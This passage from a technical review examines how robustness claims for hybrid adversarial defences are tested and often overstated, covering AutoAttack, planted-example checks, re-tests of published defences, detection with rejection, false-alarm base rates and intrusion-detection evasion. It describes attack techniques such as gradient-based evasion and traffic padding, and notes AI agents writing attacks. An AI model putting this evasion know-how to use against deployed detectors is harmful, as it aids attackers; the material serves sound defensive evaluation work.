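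Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and they plan to relax them if reliable standard attacks for the excluded classifiers appear. They keep the rules because such defences, unless they come with a proof of robustness, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. RobustBench can therefore rank the core model of a typical hybrid but not the whole hybrid.

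AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even when a model meets the rules. A network by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the input can abruptly alter which activations are kept. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then added a warning to AutoAttack, which appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy to more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient attacks. The warning is a good reason to write an adaptive attack, but its absence is only weak evidence that the result for a hybrid defence is reliable, since the combined defences may hinder all four of AutoAttack's attacks at once.

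### Planted adversarial examples

When an attack fails, either the system is robust or the attack is too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, separate the two explanations by changing the defence so that an adversarial example must exist, then checking whether the attack finds one. Their test treats each image as follows:

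1. Make random variants of the clean image, some well inside the attack bound and at least one exactly on its edge.
2. Run them all through the defence up to its last layer, and record the features that come out.
3. Train a new last layer that answers 0 for the clean image and the inner variants, and 1 for those on the edge. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the clean image.

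The variants planted on the edge of the perturbation bound are valid adversarial examples because they are within the bound and the classifier labels them differently from the clean image. Only the last layer changes, so preprocessing or an unusual architecture obstructs the attack as much as it did before. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. If the preprocessing is random, a tester should also confirm that the planted examples still work when it is run again with new random values.

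The test is useless if it is too easy, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries and compare the success rates. Adding inner variants makes the test harder, while adding variants on the edge makes it easier. They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. The attack fails the test if it never reaches that success rate on any version, or if random changes do about as well.

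One example shows how the test separates weak attacks from strong ones. A defence from 2019 had 32.32% accuracy under its developers' version of PGD, 8.16% under the self-adjusting version in AutoAttack, and 0.71% under FAB. As the testers moved the new classifier's decision boundary closer to the planted example, the first two attacks found that example less often, while FAB still found it every time.

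In all, Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. The remaining two had looked strong:

- **A defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%.** The original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code had left some of the network's internal statistics free to change during the attack, so the model was shifting while the attack ran. Freezing them and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score and cut robust accuracy to 1% or less.
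- **A detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%.** The original attack ignored the detector. One that also imitated the internal features of an ordinary image cut robust accuracy to below 12%.

A defence that includes a detector needs two versions of the test. The first plants examples that the detector accepts. The detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial task, so an attack that doesn't account for it could still pass. The second version plants examples that the detector flags and reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find a change that triggers it. An attack that passes both versions evidently accounts for the detector.

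Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the first, the attack worked, but its developers had aimed it away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot catch this flaw because the new classifier always starts with the right answer. In the second, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

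Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement. Failing it is not conclusive either, since four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95 and still broke their defences. All thirteen defences in the study turned out to be weak, so the study does not show how often a sound evaluation of a robust system would fail the test.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) went through nearly all of these tests in public. It combines random preprocessing with an ensemble inside a single network, and one version adds adversarial training. The system makes four copies of each CIFAR-10 image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, then adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly alters its contrast and colour. A large network, ResNet152, takes all four copies together as one input with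 12 channels instead of the usual three.

The ensemble consists of small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves the predictions from earlier layers at "dog". A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then does the same for each class across the layers. Each class's final score is the median, or another middle-ranking value, of its adjusted scores.

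Suppose one layer scores "cat" at 5 and "dog" at 3, a second scores them at 4 and 3, and an attack has pushed a third layer's scores to 0 and 20. The averages are 3 for "cat" and 8.7 for "dog", so the attacked layer alone changes the answer to "dog". The first subtraction takes each layer's highest score away from both of its scores, which leaves "cat" with 0, 0 and −20 and "dog" with −2, −1 and 0. The second takes away each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so the answer stays "cat".

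Taking the median also disrupts the gradient, because the final score for a class depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and which ones they are can change as the attack alters the image.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 without adversarial training, and about 78% with a light form of it. The highest accuracy for an adversarially trained network on RobustBench is still 73.71%. They also showed that attacks on their model change images in ways people can interpret. An image pushed towards "cat", for example, acquires cat-like features. Robust networks often have this property, so it seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

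#### The first attack and its bug

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. The defence's developer then found that the attack had exceeded the limit of 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8 steps from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the limit to the previous round's output instead of the original image. A colour value of 60 could rise to 68 in the first round, 76 in the second and 220 in the twentieth. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 15.8 steps after two rounds and 30.5 after four. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, within days of hearing about it.

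Fort also ran a correctly bounded attack on a stronger version of the model that combined predictions from all 54 layers the design uses. The model's preliminary accuracy under this attack was above 20% on CIFAR-100, less than half of the 48% originally reported.

Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, agreed with the model that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two images and the audience's choice of labels was restricted. The invalid images Bartoldson and colleagues found made up only about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Such images cannot explain a large drop in accuracy unless their share is far higher for Fort's model.

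#### The revised result

The corrected study, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), adds a second attack that Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had developed separately. The team trained the defence with its official code and first checked whether the original evaluation was reliable. The loss around an image had many sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when the team held the random draws constant. The original attack also found planted adversarial examples only 60% of the time.

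They then strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more draws, tuned steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and the second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

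Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while building the attack caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, more than 21 points. Adversarial examples were much easier to find for this simplified copy of the system, and they also fooled the real one. CrossMax had therefore made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. At its largest settings, the attack takes 400 steps with 100 random draws each, so it computes 40,000 gradients per image.

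The revised figures come from only 100 test images. The reported spread of 2.4 points around 10.9% covers only repeated runs on the same images, and the choice of images adds about six points of uncertainty either way. Both are far too small to explain the fall from 61.8%. The second attack reached 13.8% by itself, which makes another serious bug unlikely.

The team did not test the adversarially trained version because its developers had not released the model or its training code. The 78% claim therefore has no independent support, but the new results do not refute it. The same applies to the larger models that produced the 72% result. A fair test would start with the adversarially trained network alone, without the random copies or CrossMax, because that network may account for most of any remaining robustness.

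After the correction, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues split their own PGD attack into two programs, one that saves the adversarial images and one that loads them and tests them on the original defence. The second program should confirm that every colour value is within 8/255 of the original image and inside the valid range, and should take the correct labels from the dataset. It should also count an image as a failure if the system misclassifies the clean version, because an attack can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The files need to keep the exact values, because rounding them to 8 bits can undo part of an attack.

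### Nine defences that optimise during classification

Some defences run a small optimisation for every input, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10 in 2022 and measured each core model alone. In this table, the running time is a multiple of the core model's:

| Defence | What it adjusts for each input | Claimed | Re-measured | Core model alone | Running time |
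|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang (SODEF) | Features, by solving a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Wu | Image, to raise the loss over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Hwang | Image, to look unattacked to a second network | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao | Image, to restore its natural structure | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Alfarra | Image, to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
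| Yoon | Image, with a denoising model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Qian | Image, to look unattacked to a second network | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Chen (bound of 2/255) | Activations, to match typical ones | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Shi | Image, to make two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

The first five defences had robust core models. Four of them made the core model less robust, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the other made no difference. A classifier that handles 100 images a second on its own would take about four seconds per image with Mao's defence and be one point less robust.

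Most of these tests used 1,000 images, so some of the losses are too small to be certain. Croce, Gowal and colleagues wrote their own version of Wu's defence because its developers had not published the code. They tried it on three core models, and it weakened only the one in the table. Mao's defence normally processes images in batches of 512, but the test used batches of 50 to fit on one graphics processor, which may have weakened the defence. The finding that none of the five defences helped is more certain than the exact size of any loss.

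Alfarra's defence cannot correct a wrong answer, because it adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it has already given. This makes the confidence score high almost everywhere, so attacks that rely on the score have little to guide them. Under RayS, an attack that ignores confidence scores, the system and its core model had the same accuracy, 66.6%. Adversarial examples transferred from the core model lowered both to 63.7%.

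Wu's defence shows how an added step can do harm. It is meant to push misclassified images back to the right class, but it can also push a correctly classified image over a nearby decision boundary. An attack may therefore succeed by bringing an image close to the boundary without crossing it, because the defence may then push the image across.

Among the four defences with weak core models, only Yoon's purifier made a large difference, raising robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained still did better, at 44.04%, and needs no extra running time. Hwang's defence had a similar result on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, at a bound of 12/255. It raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, or 25.0% under a longer attack, but Croce, Gowal and colleagues could get more than 40% there with adversarial training alone.

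Most of these defences date from 2020 and 2021, and their exact figures now matter less than how they compare with the core model. Before the re-test, all nine looked useful, with claimed figures of 50% to 79%. When papers on newer hybrids report only the full system's accuracy, readers still can't tell whether the added components improve on the core model.

### Layers added to adversarial training

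Developers often present adversarial training as a way to strengthen a new layer further. Thermometer encoding is an early example. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports the original finding that combining the encoding with adversarial training was more robust than PGD-based adversarial training alone. The claimed accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was about 80%. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the combination with BPDA, its accuracy fell below the figure for adversarial training alone, which was about 50%.

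Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in many combined defences and attribute it to the attack used in training. If a layer hides the gradient, the training attack finds only weak adversarial examples, and the network learns to resist those. In the extreme case, the "attacked" training images differ from clean ones only by something like random noise. The finished system then performs badly against a tester who gets around the layer, even though it does well against the weak attack. The remedy is to train against an attack at least as strong as the one a tester would use, with BPDA or EOT where necessary.

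Tramèr and colleagues saw this fault in several defences, including ME-Net. ME-Net deletes random pixels and fills the gaps by assuming that the image has a simple overall structure. Its developers also combined it with adversarial training. People can interpret the attacks made against ME-Net, as they can with "Ensemble everything everywhere". Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues cite ME-Net as an earlier defence that had this property but only low robustness.

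Mixup Inference blends each input with other images and averages the network's predictions over many blends to dilute the attacker's change. *Mixup Inference* (2019) tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with attacks that did not account for the blending. For a network trained on blended images, it raised accuracy against the longest untargeted attack from 3.1% to 30.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 82.9%. The much simpler step of randomly rotating the input reached 18.2% against the same attack.

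Tramèr and colleagues got past Mixup Inference by attacking the full procedure, including the blending. They noted that their attack could be improved, and it scored below the pass mark when Zimmermann and colleagues tried it on planted examples. The defence is therefore probably even weaker than the original results suggest. Tramèr and colleagues also report that, for most of the thirteen defences, they could reduce accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence.

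These failures do not rule out a useful combination. When Yao and colleagues trained their network against attacks on all eight crops at once, it became more robust, at least under PGD, and its preprocessing did not hide gradients. But none of the independent re-tests described here found a layer that clearly improved an adversarially trained core model on CIFAR-10.

### Recent re-tests and automated testing

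Later work has also raised doubts about some of the stronger components. Talluri (2026) reviews several of these studies in *AUTO-ART*. Kassis and colleagues (2025) added to the earlier findings on diffusion purification by showing that even a majority vote over several purified copies fails against attacks that use correct gradients and enough random draws. DiffHammer, a separate project, reached similar conclusions.

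Core models need checking as well. Talluri writes that Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that TRADES can mask gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight β. Another group found an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A small gain over a core model may therefore disappear or grow when the core model is measured more carefully. Tests of the core model and the assembled defence should use attacks of similar strength.

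Talluri's own contribution is a free testing tool, also called AUTO-ART, with more than 50 attacks and 28 defence modules. It first runs quick checks for gradient masking, then chooses which attacks to run. One check estimates robustness from how well a network's features separate the classes, in about a thirtieth of the time an attack takes. Talluri reports that the check's rankings of CIFAR-10 models agree with AutoAttack's at a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, so about nine in ten pairs of models come out in the same order.

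Such a ranking can help a developer discard weak designs early, but it cannot establish a hybrid's robust accuracy. The study behind the quick check validated it only on convolutional networks. Talluri also reports that 92% of the configurations flagged for gradient masking had it. That figure doesn't count the masked models the tool missed, which are the dangerous ones for a tester. Talluri developed and validated the tool alone.

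Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no one could automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs an attack fitted to it. AI agents that read a defence's code and write an attack might change that. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, measures how well they do this. Talluri cites a success rate of 75% for the best agent on simplified exercises but only 13% on researchers' published code. A stronger language model scored 54% on the exercises and 21% on the published code. That code is harder partly because it depends on particular software versions and on libraries that the exercises leave out.

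Those agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. An agent that fails on most defences is still useful to a tester, because one working attack is enough to lower a robustness claim, and a separate script can check the attack in minutes.

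## Rejecting inputs and choosing an operating point

A hybrid defence that can reject inputs doesn't have to classify every attacked input correctly, because it can pass doubtful ones to a person or a slower system. Rejection improves robustness much less than many papers on detection have claimed, and when attacks are rare, most of the rejected inputs are harmless. The best defence depends on how often attacks come, how much damage they do and how much trouble a rejection causes.

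### How to count refusals

Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly when unaltered and never misclassifies after a change within the attack bound. The system can refuse an altered input without penalty, but refusing an unaltered one counts as a failure. Tramèr (2021) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that requiring correct answers on unaltered inputs rules out systems that refuse everything.

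Suppose a system gets one of ten clean images wrong, and attacks can make it misclassify three more. Its robust accuracy with rejection is 60%. If attacks can also make it refuse four of the other six images, its ordinary robust accuracy, which counts every refusal as a failure, is 20%.

Refusals can distort the figures for clean images too. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network refuse to classify the images it was least confident about. Its accuracy on clean images was 84.84% without refusals and 90.55% on the images it accepted. But it refused 13% of clean images, so it classified only 78.8% of all clean images correctly.

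A system can also reach a high robust accuracy with rejection by refusing images that have barely changed. CCAT, a 2020 method, trains a network to have low confidence on attacked images and refuses low-confidence answers. On handwritten digits, with attacks limited to a change of 0.4 per pixel, its robust accuracy with rejection was 75.5%, and it refused under 2% of clean images. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, Chen and colleagues could force a refusal by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, about five steps out of 255. If a self-driving car's sign reader had this weakness, an attacker could make it refuse to read signs with similarly small changes.

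Chen and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against a fraction of the attack bound, counting a rejection as a failure if the change to the input is smaller than that fraction of the bound. At a fraction of zero, the curve gives robust accuracy with rejection, and at one it gives ordinary robust accuracy. CCAT's score on CIFAR-10 was 27.7% at zero and fell to 0% at 0.05, which corresponds to changes of less than half a step per colour value.

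### What a good detector implies

Tramèr proved that a detector robust within a given distance implies a classifier robust within half that distance. Here a "detector" means a classifier that can refuse. Given one that is robust at 8/255, the following procedure classifies images that an attacker has changed by up to 4/255:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives an answer, return that answer.
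2. If it refuses, search every image within 4/255 for one that it accepts, and return the answer for that image.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

For a clean image on which the detector is robust, the attacked version is at most 4/255 away, so the search in step 2 covers the clean image. The detector accepts the clean image, so the search always finds something. It might find a different image, but that image is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the clean one, and the detector gives no wrong answers within that distance. The classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255 is therefore at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255.

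The search makes this classifier far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to nine whole-number values within 4 steps of its current value, so the number of candidate images has more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search would be faster but could miss the accepted images.

Conversely, a classifier robust at 4/255 can be turned into a detector robust at 8/255, which refuses an image if any other image within 4/255 gets a different label. The detector also refuses many ordinary images, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. If running time is ignored, the option to refuse therefore at most doubles the attack bound that a defense can withstand.

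An easier way to build a detector is to run a robust system alongside the deployed classifier and flag inputs on which they disagree. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) uses this comparison in a proof and notes that it fails for generative tasks, where two different answers can both be acceptable. In classification, a disagreement means at least one answer is wrong, but the robust system may be the one making the mistake, so the method also flags some ordinary inputs.

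### Checking claims about detection

Tramèr's theorem lets readers compare a claim about detection with the better-tested results for classification. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

Many papers give only a detector's error rates. Tramèr converts them by subtracting the clean error, the false-alarm rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had a clean error of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19%, which gives at least 56%. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, including these:

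| Detector | Test | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller (2019) | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram (2021) | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu (2019) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Xu (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth (2019) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

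For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed robustness implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. Raghuram's detector was also claimed to be robust on handwritten digits at a perturbation bound larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class.

The theorem doesn't prove these claims false, because a very slow classifier might be that robust. Tramèr doubts it, since robustness seems to be limited more by training data than by computing power, and his construction uses no extra data. Bartoldson and colleagues have since raised robust accuracy with more computation, but they used it in training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses it on each new input.

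Weak testing is a more likely explanation. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Certified results fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

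A claim that passes Tramèr's test may still be wrong. The test also applies only when the distance measure obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks that paste a visible patch onto an image.

### Refusing near a decision boundary

Chen and colleagues built a practical detector along the lines of Tramèr's reverse construction. Their method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), runs a short PGD attack on every incoming image and refuses the image if the network's answer changes. On CIFAR-10 the search covers about 1.4 steps per colour value. The table compares two adversarially trained networks with and without CPR at 8/255:

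| System | Clean images refused | Correct answers, all clean images | Robust accuracy with rejection | Ordinary robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| The same with CPR | 9.6% | 80.5% | 56.7% | at most 44.4% |
| TRADES | 0% | 82.1% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| The same with CPR | 9.6% | 78.0% | 57.1% | at most 45.9% |

CPR raises robust accuracy by eight or nine percentage points if refusing an attacked image is harmless. If a refusal is as bad as a mistake, CPR can only make results worse, because it only turns answers into refusals. It also reduces correct answers on clean images by about four percentage points. Its ten PGD steps and two forward passes take about 22 times as much computation as the network alone.

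These gains are more believable than most because Chen and colleagues tested with attacks they designed to cause errors that the detector accepts. TRADES with CPR scored 61.5% under AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, and 57.2% under their strongest single attack.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo et al., 2023) combines refusal near a decision boundary with transduction (training the network on the unlabelled inputs it is about to classify, including any attacked ones). The reported robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.9%, compared with 51.6% for the same method without refusals. The system refused 20.8% of inputs, so refusals may account for up to 20.8 of the 73.9 points. The result is below Tramèr's limit of 79%, but it supports that limit only weakly because his theorem assumes a detector that doesn't change with the inputs. The method also has to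 retrain for each batch, so it can't be used where answers are needed immediately.

The version without transduction reached 63.4% while rejecting 38.4% of inputs. Another table in the paper gives 45.8% for an adversarially trained network with rejection under the same type of attack, so the 63.4% figure needs checking.

Other researchers build the penalty for refusing into training. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) studies which training losses suit a classifier under attack when refusing an input is penalized less than misclassifying it.

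### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs and attackers have altered 0.1% of them. Its detector flags 90% of attacked inputs and 1% of ordinary ones. The detector catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary inputs. Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, about 8%, are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

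People tend to focus on a 1% false-alarm rate and forget how rare attacks are, which is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. Chen and colleagues set most of their CIFAR-10 detectors to reject about 5% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. If 0.1% of inputs were attacks, only about 2% of the alarms at that setting would be real, even if the detector caught every attack.

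*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the same problem in practice. Its models for detecting malicious commands among ordinary ones produced far more false alarms than their developers expected. The developers still preferred extra alarms, checked by human analysts, to missed attacks. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) warns that wrongly flagged inputs may never get classified, which can make a detector impractical. At five minutes per alarm, checking the 10,890 alarms above would take about 900 hours.

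Using two detectors changes both error rates. The system can raise an alarm when either detector flags an input or only when both do. The table assumes two detectors like the one above. In the last two rows, their decisions have a correlation of 0.5 on attacked inputs and on ordinary ones, and the figures come from the co-failure formula:

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
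|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Either flags, independent | 990 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Both flag, independent | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Either flags, correlated | 945 | 14,935 | 6% |
| Both flag, correlated | 855 | 5,045 | 14% |

Requiring both detectors to agree removes almost all false alarms if their mistakes are independent, but only about half if they are correlated. Correlation is likely, because a blurred or oddly lit picture may trigger both. The rule is also weak against an adaptive attacker, who only has to evade the easier detector. If either detector can raise an alarm alone, the attacker has to evade both, though He and colleagues evaded three detectors at once.

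### Setting the threshold

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two ways to decide how often a system should refuse. The designer can assign penalties to errors and refusals and minimise the total, or can fix either the share of inputs to answer or the acceptable error rate and optimise the other. Assigning penalties is better for security, where a missed attack may do far more damage than a false alarm. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) likewise recommends the decision with the lowest expected penalty over the one least likely to be wrong.

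The invented figures below are for one detector at three thresholds, with 1,000 attacks among 1,000,000 inputs. The unit of cost is one human review. Every alarm costs one review, every missed attack succeeds, and reviewers make no mistakes:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Total if an attack costs 10 | Total if it costs 50 | Total if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
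| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 5,599 | 21,599 | 401,599 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 11,890 | 15,890 | 110,890 |
| Loose | 97% | 5% | 51,220 | 52,420 | 80,920 |

The best threshold moves from strict to loose as attacks become more harmful. If an attack is only as bad as having to do ten reviews, the medium threshold is worse than having no detector.

### Choosing between defences

The same reasoning applies to systems that always answer. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, then

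expected accuracy = (1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

Suppose an undefended model has 97% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, and a defended one has 93% and 70%. The defended model loses 4 points on ordinary inputs and gains 70 on attacked ones. If a fraction q of inputs are attacked, it is more accurate overall when 70q > 4(1 − q), or when q is above 4/74, about 5.4%. At q = 1%, the undefended model has an overall accuracy of 96.0%, compared with 92.8% for the defended model. At q = 10%, the accuracies are 87.3% and 90.7%.

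Better adversarial training has lowered this threshold. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network does better than RobustBench's undefended network once attackers alter about 15% of the inputs, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network does so at about 1.5%. The second figure would be higher if the undefended network matched Bartoldson and colleagues' in size and extra training data. Designers can use the same calculation to choose the weight β in TRADES or the balance in a mixed network.

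The formula assumes that every attack is as strong as the best one tried. If real attackers use crude methods that leave the undefended model with 50% accuracy and the defended one with 80%, the threshold rises from 5.4% to 11.8%. The threshold also rises if later tests show that the defence is weaker than its developers reported.

When errors have different costs, the defended model is better if

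q / (1 − q) > (clean accuracy lost · cost of an ordinary error) / (robust accuracy gained · cost of a successful attack)

If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the right side is 4/7,000, and the defence is worthwhile once about one input in 1,750 is an attack. The opposite may be true for a spam filter. If losing a real message is ten times as bad as letting spam through, the defence is worthwhile only once about 36% of inputs are attacks.

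The calculation can include delay by setting a deadline and counting late answers as wrong. If the defended model misses the deadline on 5% of inputs, its accuracies fall to 88.4% and 66.5%, and the threshold rises from 5.4% to 11.5%. A defence that takes dozens of times as long as its core model may miss every deadline, whatever its accuracy. Running a slow detector only on inputs that a fast one has flagged avoids most of the delay, but the slow detector then never checks attacks that the fast one misses.

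### Why the attack rate changes

The share of attacked inputs is hard to measure. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that cost calculations may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are. Counting alarms isn't enough to determine this share. The detector in the first example flags 1.089% of all inputs when 0.1% are attacks and its false-alarm rate is 1%. It would flag the same percentage with no attacks if its false-alarm rate were 1.089%, and few developers know that rate so precisely on live inputs.

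Attackers also respond to the defence. Suppose they alter 6% of inputs when the 97% model is in use, but only 1% when the 93% model is, because many move on to easier targets. If the owner of the defended model measures the 1% rate and uses it in the formula for both models, removing the defence appears to raise accuracy from 92.8% to 96.0%. But without the defence, attacks return to 6% and accuracy falls to 91.2%. The comparison therefore needs a separate estimate of the attack rate for each model.

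A defence can also increase the number of attacks. With a robust accuracy of 70%, about three attempts in ten succeed. If attempts are independent and cost nothing, a determined attacker needs 3.3 of them on average to succeed instead of one, and does the same damage as before. Robust accuracy is worth more when the system limits repeated queries or charges for each one, because the attacker can't retry as freely.

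## Combined defences in intrusion, malware and text detection

Developers of hybrid defences for intrusion and text detection often report larger gains than image researchers do, but their tests are usually weaker. Many tests alter network traffic in ways no real sender could, and few attack the whole system. The best-tested design here, for Android malware, combines adversarial training with an adversarial-input detector. It withstood most of the adaptive attacks its developers tried.

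### What an attacker can change

The values in a network flow depend on one another, whereas any combination of pixel values is still an image. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) points out that standard attacks don't account for this. FGSM, for example, puts fractions into features that can only be 0 or 1.

The invented flow below comes from a botnet. A feature-level attack moves each value by 5% in whichever direction helps it evade the detector. In the last column, the sender adds two 60-byte packets to the real traffic instead:

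| Feature | Original | Feature-level attack | Padding by the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (seconds) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Packets sent | 10 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Bytes sent | 1,200 | 1,260 | 1,320 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 120 | 114 | 110 |
| Packets per second | 5.0 | 5.25 | 5.0 |
| Uses TCP (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

No real traffic could produce the third column. A flow can't contain 9.5 packets, and rounding that number doesn't make the other values consistent. Sending 1,260 bytes in 9.5 packets gives a mean packet size of 133 bytes, not 114, and sending 9.5 packets over 2.1 seconds gives a rate of 4.5 packets per second, not 5.25. The padded flow is consistent, and its ten original packets still carry the botnet's commands.

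A feature-level test can therefore count an impossible flow as a successful attack, or miss a practical one because the change is too large. The padding, for example, raised the packet count by 20%, but the limit allows only 5%. Realistic attacks can also be very effective. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) reports that its generated flows got past neural-network detectors 99% of the time with full access to the model, 85% in a black-box setting and 70% in a more restricted one.

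Malware has to keep working after an attacker modifies it, but the changes don't have to be small. The attacker can add thousands of unused instructions without the user noticing. Translating a change in features back into a program is hard, because code added to alter one feature often alters others. Changes to text should preserve its meaning, which is difficult to check automatically.

A missed intrusion can compromise a whole network, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. False alarms add up quickly, however, when attacks are rare. Intruders usually want malicious traffic to pass as harmless, while ordinary users have no reason to disguise theirs. A realistic test would therefore alter only the malicious inputs and measure false alarms on unaltered harmless ones.

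### Adversarial training for intrusion detection

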